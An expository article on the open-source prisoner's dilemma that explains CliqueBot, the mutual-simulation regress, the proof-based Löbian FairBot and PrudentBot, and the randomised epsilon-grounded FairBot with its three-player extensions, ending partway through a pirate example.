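# Two ways out of the mutual-simulation regress in the open-source prisoner's dilemma: the Löbian FairBot and the epsilon-grounded FairBot

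## Programs that read each other, and why mutual simulation never ends

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game-theoretic model of a failure to cooperate. In the open-source version, two players each write a program to play the game once on their behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it picks a move. This access makes stable cooperation possible where the ordinary game rules it out. But if each program decides by running the other, neither ever finishes. Researchers have found two main ways to avoid this, one using mathematical proof and the other stopping at random.

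### The game and its payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran it as an experiment at the RAND Corporation in 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Many sets of payoffs produce the dilemma. The ones below come from Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

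| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Oesterheld tells a simple story that fits these numbers. Each player can either take 1 for themselves or give 3 to the other player, and each cares only about their own total. If both give, each gets 3, and if both take, each gets 1. If one takes while the other gives, the taker gets 4 and the giver gets nothing.

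Defection dominates cooperation, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds two weaker arguments for defecting: it guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may yield 0, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. So two players who each reason correctly about their own payoff get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Players who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other in later rounds, but a single round doesn't allow this.

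### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and its output is the player's move in the original game. X(Y) denotes the move that program X makes when its input is the code of program Y. If player 1 submits X and player 2 submits Y, they receive the payoffs listed in the table for the moves X(Y) and Y(X).

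A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium with programs in place of moves. The players still care only about their own payoffs and choose without a binding agreement. But player 2's move can now depend on what player 1 submitted, so the dominance argument no longer holds, because a player who changes programs may also change the other program's move.

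Tennenholtz (2004) coined the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium*. In the paper's example, two programmers with programs on a shared computer must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their space, but each does best if only the other does. The idea is older, and Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard arrived at it independently and credited the economist Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their own code numbers written on their foreheads. Ariel Rubinstein also discussed the idea in a 1998 book on bounded rationality.

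### CliqueBot, and what one space does to it

Two baseline programs ignore the code they receive. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. Two CooperateBots do not form an equilibrium, since either player could earn 4 by switching to DefectBot. Two DefectBots form an equilibrium because every program earns either 1 or 0 against DefectBot, so neither player can improve on 1 by switching.

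All four of the early authors found a program that does better. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two copies of CliqueBot form an equilibrium. When both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviating player earns at most 1.

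A program can contain a full description of itself and compare other programs against it, as Howard showed by printing a 37-line example in BASIC. The second half of the program stores the text of the first half as data, and the program checks an incoming listing against that data twice, once for each half.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects. Its weakness is that it compares texts. If two people independently have the same idea and one of them types an extra space, the programs still run the same way, but each detects a mismatch and defects, so both players earn 1. Rewording has the same effect, as in Oesterheld's example to Filan of a player who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on one exact text, but this is probably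 not possible for players who write at different times or whose programs do much else besides playing this game. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, therefore judges the CliqueBot equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

One way to patch this is to add a list of acceptable source codes to the program, but somebody then has to work out in advance, outside the program, who belongs on the list. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma, so that two otherwise different programs could recognise each other. Less text would have to match, but an extra space inside the subroutine would still break it. A more ambitious patch would test whether the two programs behave alike, even if their code differs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium* that no general procedure can decide this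 for arbitrary programs. Even a perfect test of behaviour would miss some of the intended partners because, as Filan observes, two differently worded CliqueBots behave differently. When each is shown the first one's code, the first cooperates and the second defects.

The setting therefore permits cooperation without forcing it, and it permits many other outcomes, so program equilibrium alone does not determine which program a player should write. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, provided each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold them to, which here is 1. In one equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time, for expected payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. The player with 1.8 accepts this because switching to any other program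 would make the other player's program always defect, leaving a payoff of at most 1.

### The mirror program

If the trouble with CliqueBot is that it responds to how the opponent is written, the natural repair is to respond to what the opponent does. The opponent's code is available, so a program can run it. The mirror program runs its opponent, with the mirror program's own code as the opponent's input, and copies the resulting move:

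```
Mirror(Opponent):
    return Opponent(Mirror)
```

This works well against simple opponents. CooperateBot returns "cooperate", so the mirror program cooperates. DefectBot and CliqueBot both return "defect", so it defects against them. The spacing and wording of the opponent's code make no difference. Any deterministic opponent that reaches a decision receives the same move in return, so it earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and it can't get the temptation payoff of 4. If one player could publish the mirror program first, the other player's best reply would be to cooperate.

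The players submit at the same time, however, and both may have the same good idea. Let A and B be two mirror programs by different authors. To find player 1's move, the computer starts A(B):

```
A(B) runs B(A) and waits
    B(A) runs A(B) and waits
        A(B) runs B(A) and waits
            B(A) runs A(B) and waits
                ...
```

The third line repeats the first, so after two levels of simulation the computation is back at the call it started with and has gained no information. No call in the chain ever returns a move. Suppose one did, and take the first to do so. A mirror program returns a move only after the call one level below has returned one, so that lower call must have returned even earlier, which is a contradiction. Player 2's program, B(A), starts an identical chain. On a physical computer, the suspended calls would pile up until the memory ran out.

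Howard noticed this mutual-simulation regress in 1988, remarking that if the opponent attempts the same kind of forecast, "both programs will compute indefinitely". Theorists have handled the resulting gap in the rules in different ways. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, in which every program halts, so nobody could write a mirror program in it. Oesterheld assigns a default move, such as defection, to programs that never halt, and under that rule two mirror programs earn their players 1 each. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt. None of these conventions produces the cooperation that both players wanted from their mirror programs.

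### Two outcomes that both fit the rules

A cleverer method of calculation could not find where the regress leads, because the two programs' rules do not determine an outcome. Each program's rule is "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates". The programs obey both rules if they both cooperate, and also if they both defect. If one cooperates and the other defects, both have broken their rules.

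Van der Hoek and colleagues made this precise by defining a coherent outcome as one in which every move satisfies the condition that its program attaches to it. They found exactly two coherent outcomes for a pair of such strategies, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about two players who each resolve to imitate the other, and adds that if one player imitates while the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. Because conditions on each other's moves may have several solutions or none, Barasz and colleagues object that looking for consistent solutions is not by itself an algorithm.

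Nothing in the mirror program's rule favors mutual cooperation over mutual defection, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout leaves the rule unchanged. Any method of breaking the regress has to treat the two moves differently, and how it does so determines which of the two outcomes the players get.

### Why a time limit does not help

The obvious fix is a time limit. Howard considered a program that simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's move if one appears, and defects otherwise. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* calls a version with a one-second limit BudgetBot. Such a program always halts, and it still matches the moves of simple opponents that finish quickly.

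Suppose two of these programs play each other, each with a limit of N steps. The outer program simulates the inner one for N steps. Before the inner program can give up and defect, it must spend N steps on its own simulation, plus a few more to start that simulation and report a move. The outer program therefore reaches its limit without an answer and defects, and the other player's program does the same. Both programs also defect if their limits are unequal. The one with the smaller limit still times out, and the one with the larger limit has time to predict this correctly and copy the defection. Giving each nested simulation a shrinking share of one budget does not help either, because the innermost call runs out first and defects, and every call above it copies that move.

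The time limit supplies the missing asymmetry, but it favors defection. Both programs would have cooperated with a cooperator, but they defect because neither can establish in time that it faces one. The result is not even a program equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by switching to CooperateBot, which answers at once and receives cooperation in return. The other player would then do better still by switching to DefectBot.

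Changing the default to "cooperate if time runs out" makes two such programs cooperate with each other, but it also makes both exploitable. An opponent can read the limit in the source code, idle for N + 1 steps, and then defect, for a payoff of 4. Limiting levels of simulation instead of steps has a similar problem. If a program allows ten nested levels and cooperates at the bottom, the copy that its opponent faces in the first simulation has only nine levels left. The opponent can use this difference to distinguish the simulation from the real game, cooperating with the nine-level program and defecting against the ten-level one.

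A program that satisfactorily escapes the regress must halt against copies of itself as well as against simple opponents. It must cooperate with suitable partners however they are written, since two strangers will rarely write the same source code. It must also give opponents no reason to defect, so a player who submits a defecting program against it should expect less than the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation.

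## Cooperating on the strength of a proof: the Löbian FairBot

The mirror program fails because it has to wait for its opponent to finish running. But a program can also find out what another program does without running it. Anyone who reads CooperateBot's source code can work out that it always cooperates, and a program can do the same by searching for a mathematical proof. The Löbian FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects:

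```
LöbianFairBot(Opponent):
    if PA proves "Opponent(LöbianFairBot) = cooperate":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so PA can prove statements about what programs return. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a computer can check it.

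The Löbian FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because there is a short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot because no such proof exists, provided PA proves only true statements. The harder case is two copies of FairBot playing each other. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving that they cooperate. Slepnev posted early proofs about programs of this kind in *AI cooperation in practice* in 2010, and warned that the argument was "probably wrong or incomplete". Other forum members checked it, and Barasz and colleagues later published his proof for FairBot with his permission.

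### Why most people expect defection

At first sight, searching for proofs has the same problem as simulation. Call the two programs F1 and F2. F1 cooperates only if it finds a proof that F2 cooperates, but F2 cooperates only if it finds a proof that F1 cooperates, and so on. A proof that spelled out every step would be infinitely long, so both searches seem bound to fail and both programs seem bound to defect.

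Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that this reasoning is common. They call the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Over several talks, about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty had around five minutes to discuss in small groups what DUPOC does against itself. About 95 percent guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. That guess is wrong, because a proof can use a sentence that refers to its own provability instead of working through the regress step by step.

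### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for the statement "P is provable in PA". Numbers can encode proofs as well as programs, so □P is itself a statement about numbers, and PA can prove things about it. The notation PA ⊢ P means that PA does prove P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

**If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.**

In words, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. So PA can prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the conditional seems to express only a harmless trust in PA, and one would expect PA to prove it for every P. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P means that PA never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second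 incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem starts from a self-referential sentence. For any P, a standard result in logic guarantees a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P":

PA ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P)

A comment on *AI cooperation in practice* quotes a sentence of the same form from Slepnev's argument, under the name "box".

The proof also needs three basic facts about provability. Whenever PA proves X, it also proves □X. PA proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, then so is Y. And PA proves □X → □□X, meaning that if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable. Now suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P. Then PA proves each of these lines:

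1. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), because Ψ is provably equivalent to □Ψ → P.
2. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P), from line 1 and the second fact.
3. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by the third fact.
4. □Ψ → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □Ψ → P, from line 4 and the assumption that □P → P.
6. Ψ, because line 5 is equivalent to Ψ.
7. □Ψ, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

### Two differently written programs

Let F1 and F2 now be two Löbian FairBots by different authors, with different wording and spacing. Let A be the statement "F1 cooperates with F2" and B the statement "F2 cooperates with F1". F1 cooperates if PA proves B, and F2 cooperates if PA proves A. Both facts follow from the source code, so PA proves □B → A and □A → B. Barasz and colleagues combine them as follows:

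1. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from the two facts together.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of P. So PA proves "A and B". F1 therefore finds a proof of B, F2 finds a proof of A, and both cooperate.

The regress ends because a finite proof can describe the opponent's search without carrying it out. Unlike a mirror program, F1 never runs its opponent. It checks candidate proofs one by one until it finds a proof of B, while F2 separately searches for a proof of A. The argument uses only one fact about F2's search, that it would find a proof of A if one existed.

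Oesterheld described to Filan a variant of the program that makes this less mysterious. It cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, the other program cooperates". Against an exact copy, the two halves of that statement are identical, so the proof is trivial. Extra spaces in one copy make the proof only slightly longer. Critch and colleagues show that this variant also cooperates with DUPOC.

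Mutual defection was the other outcome consistent with the mirror programs' rules. The Löbian FairBot excludes it by treating the two moves differently, since it looks for a proof of cooperation and defects only by default. As Oesterheld points out, the logic doesn't depend on what the moves are called, so a program that looked for a proof of defection would get the opposite result. Critch and colleagues call such a program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, by the same argument from Löb's theorem, even though CUPOD sounds kinder than DUPOC because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Programs that simulate each other under a time limit end up at their default move, whereas programs that search for proofs end up at the move they are trying to prove.

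### What the program guarantees

The Löbian FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, and by soundness the opponent then does. An opponent therefore can't earn the temptation payoff of 4. Two Löbian FairBots already earn 3 each, so neither player would gain by switching to another program, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

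Cooperation doesn't require a shared programming language, because the proofs concern what the programs do. Barasz and colleagues add that the two programs don't need the same proof system either, as long as both systems include a common core that can carry out the argument above. For example, one program could use PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and the other PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

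However, the program using "PA is inconsistent" would be exploitable. An opponent could search for a PA proof of 0 = 1, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. The false axiom implies that this opponent will find a proof and cooperate, so the program will cooperate with it. The opponent will actually defect and earn 4.

### From provability to a program that halts

The pseudocode above is not yet a runnable program, because provability in PA is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every statement, whether PA proves it. If the Löbian FairBot searched through all possible proofs, its search against DefectBot would never end, so it would never defect.

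DUPOC(k) searches only proofs of up to k characters and then gives up, so it always halts. But Löb's original theorem no longer applies, because it places no limit on the length of proofs. Andrew Critch published a version for bounded proofs in 2019. Let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. Critch's theorem then implies that p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold.

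The proof must also be short enough for DUPOC(k) to find, which it is when k is large. A single general proof covers every k above the threshold, and its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k adds length mainly because k must be written down, and that added length grows only with the number of digits in k. Oesterheld notes that the two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough.

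"Large enough k" means k above this threshold, but the theorem doesn't give the threshold's value. With k = 10, DUPOC would defect even against CooperateBot, since no useful proof fits in ten characters. Critch and colleagues consider a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, ample for a proof about a program as simple as DefectBot.

The theorem also doesn't make the search fast. Critch and colleagues assume for simplicity that the program tries every possible text in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. There are more strings of 300 binary digits than atoms in the observable universe, and a proof of this kind would be far longer than 300 digits. They reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the program tried the right proof first, two copies would cooperate in a fraction of a second.

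That reply is correct, but it works best for opponents the author has anticipated, so it again requires some of the coordination that CliqueBot needed. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and tolerance for differently written partners. They conjecture that two copies of DUPOC using cleverer search methods could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave building them and finding out how much their code could differ as an open problem.

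A proof that the opponent will probably cooperate can be enough. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For q of at least one half and large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.99, this lower bound is 0.98.

### A computer-checked theory, and DUPOC against CUPOD

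Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so it helps to have a computer check them. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, did this for the bounded theory in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of these establish that the proof system can verify its own proofs without the verification becoming too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for two copies of DUPOC to cooperate. They did not calculate the threshold for k, and they established each outcome by proof because they consider running the searches "computationally impractical".

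Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, which suggests that they should make opposite moves. But swapping the words in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues built a system in which it does. Its axioms assign the numbers 0 and 1 to the two moves without specifying which move gets which number, so swapping the moves turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC and CUPOD must therefore make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every k when both programs have the same limit.

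With the payoffs used here, DUPOC's player earns 4 and CUPOD's earns nothing. CUPOD cooperates because its search for a proof of defection fails, but DUPOC defects because it finds no proof within its limit that CUPOD will cooperate. A Löbian FairBot cooperates only if it can prove within k characters that its opponent will cooperate, so it treats a cooperative opponent whose code is too hard to analyse the same way as a defector.

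The formalisation also exposed a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had stated that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If it finds a proof, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that for large k DIMCID defects against everyone.

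### Should a program cooperate with CooperateBot?

The Löbian FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 3, though it could earn 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect, because many things that aren't agents resemble CooperateBot. Their deliberately silly example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

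They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also tests how its opponent treats DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(Opponent):
    if PA proves "Opponent(PrudentBot) = cooperate"
       and PA+1 proves "Opponent(DefectBot) = defect":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table lists the payoff for submitting each program against four opponents.

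| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Löbian FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Löbian FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to cooperate with the Löbian FairBot. It has to prove that the Löbian FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that PA contains no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. Ruling this out requires the axiom that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. With the axiom added, the second test succeeds, and the first succeeds by the two-program argument from Löb's theorem. Two copies of PrudentBot cooperate for the same reason, but they would not if both tests used plain PA.

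This result is less certain for programs that have to halt. Duclaux and colleagues examined a PrudentBot that limits proofs to k characters in both of its tests. To cooperate with its own copy, it must prove within k characters that another search of k characters fails. Whether such short proofs exist depends on an open problem in logic. For large k, two copies cooperate if the proofs exist and defect otherwise.

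In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld calls PrudentBot's test "hacky". A player would like to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected, and how the opponent treats DefectBot is only a rough guide to that. For example, a program might defect against DefectBot's exact source code and cooperate with everything else. PrudentBot would cooperate with this program, although almost any defecting program other than DefectBot would earn 4 against it.

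Oesterheld also doubts that defecting against CooperateBot is always wise. A strategic player might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program, here called Checker, that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. If the two are equally likely, PrudentBot averages 2.5, earning 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against Checker, while the Löbian FairBot earns 3 against both. A cleverer opponent could cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against Checker, so the strategic player would add a third program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with Checker, and so on up a hierarchy. Someone who meets CooperateBot can't tell whether it is a careless submission or the bottom of such a hierarchy.

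Filan objects that most things in the world are more like a water bottle than a strategic opponent, and that people who enter real tournaments do submit naive programs. Oesterheld largely agrees about tournaments. He guesses that perhaps 30 percent of entries don't do anything useful, and he thinks a player there should mostly try to exploit programs like CooperateBot. He would be more careful if he knew the opponent's author had published on program equilibrium.

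The disagreement is therefore mostly about which opponents to expect. In the simple case with only CooperateBot and Checker, defecting against CooperateBot gains 1 each time the opponent is CooperateBot and loses 2 each time it is Checker. This is a net gain only if CooperateBot is more than twice as common as Checker, which seems likely in an amateur tournament and much less likely among experts. A program could try to judge which kind of opponent it faces before choosing, but as Filan notes, the added complexity would make it harder for other programs to prove that it cooperates.

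## Simulating with a small chance of stopping: the epsilon-grounded FairBot

The Löbian FairBot can cooperate only with opponents whose code it can analyse. Running an opponent requires no analysis, so the mirror program would be the simpler choice if two of them ever finished. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld showed that a small change is enough. The epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates at once with a small probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result:

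```
EpsilonFairBot(Opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return Opponent(EpsilonFairBot)
```

The idea first appeared on online forums. In 2013, during a discussion of an upcoming tournament for programs that read each other's code, a forum member posted essentially this program under the name MimicBot. Jessica Taylor later described a related program, NicerBot, in a comment that Oesterheld's paper cites. NicerBot also cooperates outright with probability ε, but otherwise it consults an oracle, an imaginary device that reports how likely the opponent is to cooperate, and cooperates with that probability. No ordinary computer could supply such an oracle, but the epsilon-grounded FairBot can be written in a few lines of any programming language that has random numbers.

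### Two copies always halt and always cooperate

When two of these programs meet, each starts the same chain of simulations that never ended for the mirror programs. But at every level, the program now has a probability ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. The chance that the chain reaches n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

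The chain can end only with a program that cooperates. Each program above it copies that move, up to the real game, so two copies always cooperate, however small ε is. The same is true if the two programs are worded differently or use different values of ε. Only one of the values has to be above zero, so the epsilon-grounded FairBot also halts and cooperates with the original mirror program.

The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01. Much longer chains are rare. With ε = 0.1, about one game in 200 reaches 50 nested simulations.

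Filan finds this wasteful, since the two programs call each other for a long time and get no information until the last call. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a compiler could remove most of the waste. It could detect that each level only copies the level below, draw the length of the chain directly from the right probability distribution, and skip the calls. For two epsilon-grounded FairBots it wouldn't need the length, because the answer is always "cooperate".

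### What a defector earns

An opponent that cooperates with the epsilon-grounded FairBot earns 3, because the FairBot cooperates whether it stops at once or copies. An opponent that defects earns 4 with probability ε, when the FairBot cooperates without looking, and 1 the rest of the time. Its expected payoff is

4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 2/3. Mixing the two moves doesn't help. An opponent that cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q, which is highest at q = 1 when ε is below 2/3. So two copies form a program equilibrium for 0 < ε ≤ 2/3. The 2/3 limit is specific to the payoffs used here.

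The epsilon-grounded FairBot is simpler than the Löbian FairBot but, unlike it, is not strictly unexploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, earning 0 when it does, so its player averages 1 − ε instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

| ε | Average nested simulations between two copies | Opponent's payoff for defecting | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
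| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Reducing ε makes the loss as small as the player likes, but a loss ten times smaller requires chains roughly ten times longer.

### Why the stopping has to be random

A fixed limit on the number of levels would also end the chain, but it would let an opponent distinguish the simulation from the real game. The epsilon-grounded FairBot has no level counter, so its opponent receives the same source code as input in the real game and in every simulation, and cannot tell them apart. A deterministic opponent therefore makes the same move in both, and one that randomises cooperates with the same probability in both. The only way to make the simulation return "cooperate" is to submit a program that also cooperates in the real game.

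This argument assumes that the opponent has no information except the source code. On a real computer, a program might be able to count the suspended calls above it, and a count of zero would reveal that it is playing the real game and not a simulated one. Whoever runs the game has to hide such information from the programs.

### Tit for tat in a single round

Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The epsilon-grounded FairBot does much the same within a single game, and Oesterheld described the idea to Filan as "instantaneous tit-for-tat". Cooperating with probability ε corresponds to the first round, when there is no earlier move to copy, and the simulation corresponds to the previous round.

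The payoffs match as well. Suppose a repeated game ends with probability ε after each round, so it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + (1/ε − 1). Dividing by the expected number of rounds gives 1 + 3ε, the same as a defector's expected payoff against the epsilon-grounded FairBot.

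Oesterheld turned this similarity into a general method for two-player games. The programmer chooses what the program does in the ε case and how it responds to the opponent's simulated move. The method can turn any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program, which inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. In a game with several degrees of cooperation, for example, a program could always cooperate slightly more than its simulated opponent, so that moves gradually become more cooperative from one level of simulation to the next.

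Many good strategies depend on more than the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it needs both players' last moves. A program could try to collect this information by running several simulations per call, but the chain of simulations would become a branching tree that may never stop growing.

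### Three players and the growing tree

Games with three players have the same difficulty. The natural program would cooperate at once with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. Each call then starts 2(1 − ε) new calls on average. With ε = 0.1 this is 1.8, so the tenth level contains about 357 simulations on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the general figure as n(1 − ε) new calls for n opponents.

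Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2 such a program may never halt. Let h be the probability that a call halts. It halts if it stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and for ε below 1/2 the smaller one is the probability that the program halts. With ε = 0.1 it is 1/9, so the program runs forever eight times out of nine. Raising ε above 1/2 would solve the problem, but more than half the time the program would then cooperate without simulating its opponent.

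Simulating one opponent chosen at random limits the number of calls, and in some games this is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2. If everyone copies a randomly chosen opponent, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. This works because a player who detects a defection can punish it by defecting against everyone, without knowing who defected first.

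Other games require players to punish the right player. In another of their examples, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to all three players or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them only by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may be the culprit, or may be responding to a defection by player 3 one level further down in the nested simulations. Player 1 can't tell which, and punishing the wrong player would reward the culprit.

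### Making every simulation stop together

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds the first number below ε. If that number is at the start of the list, the program moves at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, on shortened versions of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front.

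For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the list begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first one below 0.1. The real programs simulate everyone on the lists beginning 0.35 and 0.04. Programs given the list beginning 0.04 move at once, and those given the list beginning 0.35 first simulate everyone on the list beginning 0.04. Every branch of the tree therefore ends at 0.04. The real programs obtain everyone's moves at two earlier steps, which amounts to the history of a repeated game, so they can use strategies such as grim trigger.

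A program can use the list to work out how many levels lie below it, but not whether there are any above it, so the list doesn't act as a visible countdown that an opponent could exploit. With a fixed limit of ten levels, only the real program has all ten left. Here the number of levels is random, so a simulated program with two levels below it is in exactly the same position as a real one that happened to draw two.

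The tree still contains an enormous number of calls, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of these calls are duplicates. Each step has only as many different simulations as there are players, so a computer can store each result and reuse it. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected time then grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, provided the strategies are quick to compute.

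Cooper and colleagues prove that when these programs share random numbers, they can achieve in equilibrium any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. They credit DiGiovanni and Clifton with an earlier construction (2023) in which an outside device makes the programs stop at the same depth.

The repair requires more agreement between the programmers than the two-player program did. The exact match with a repeated game depends on everyone using the same random numbers and the same ε. If one player chooses a slightly different ε, the programs still halt, but the theorem no longer applies. The programs also have to punish players who base their moves on private random numbers, because the others can't predict those moves. Filan doubts that independent programmers would all think of this rule, and Oesterheld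 concedes that in some games private randomness may be harmless enough to leave unpunished.

### What fails without shared random numbers

If no shared list exists, each program can pass its own private random numbers to its simulations. The programs still halt, but different players simulate different histories. One program's simulation may show a third player defecting while another's shows everyone cooperating, and neither history has to match what the third player does in the real game.

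Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. The others can prevent this only if both hire lawyers, in which case all three get 9.

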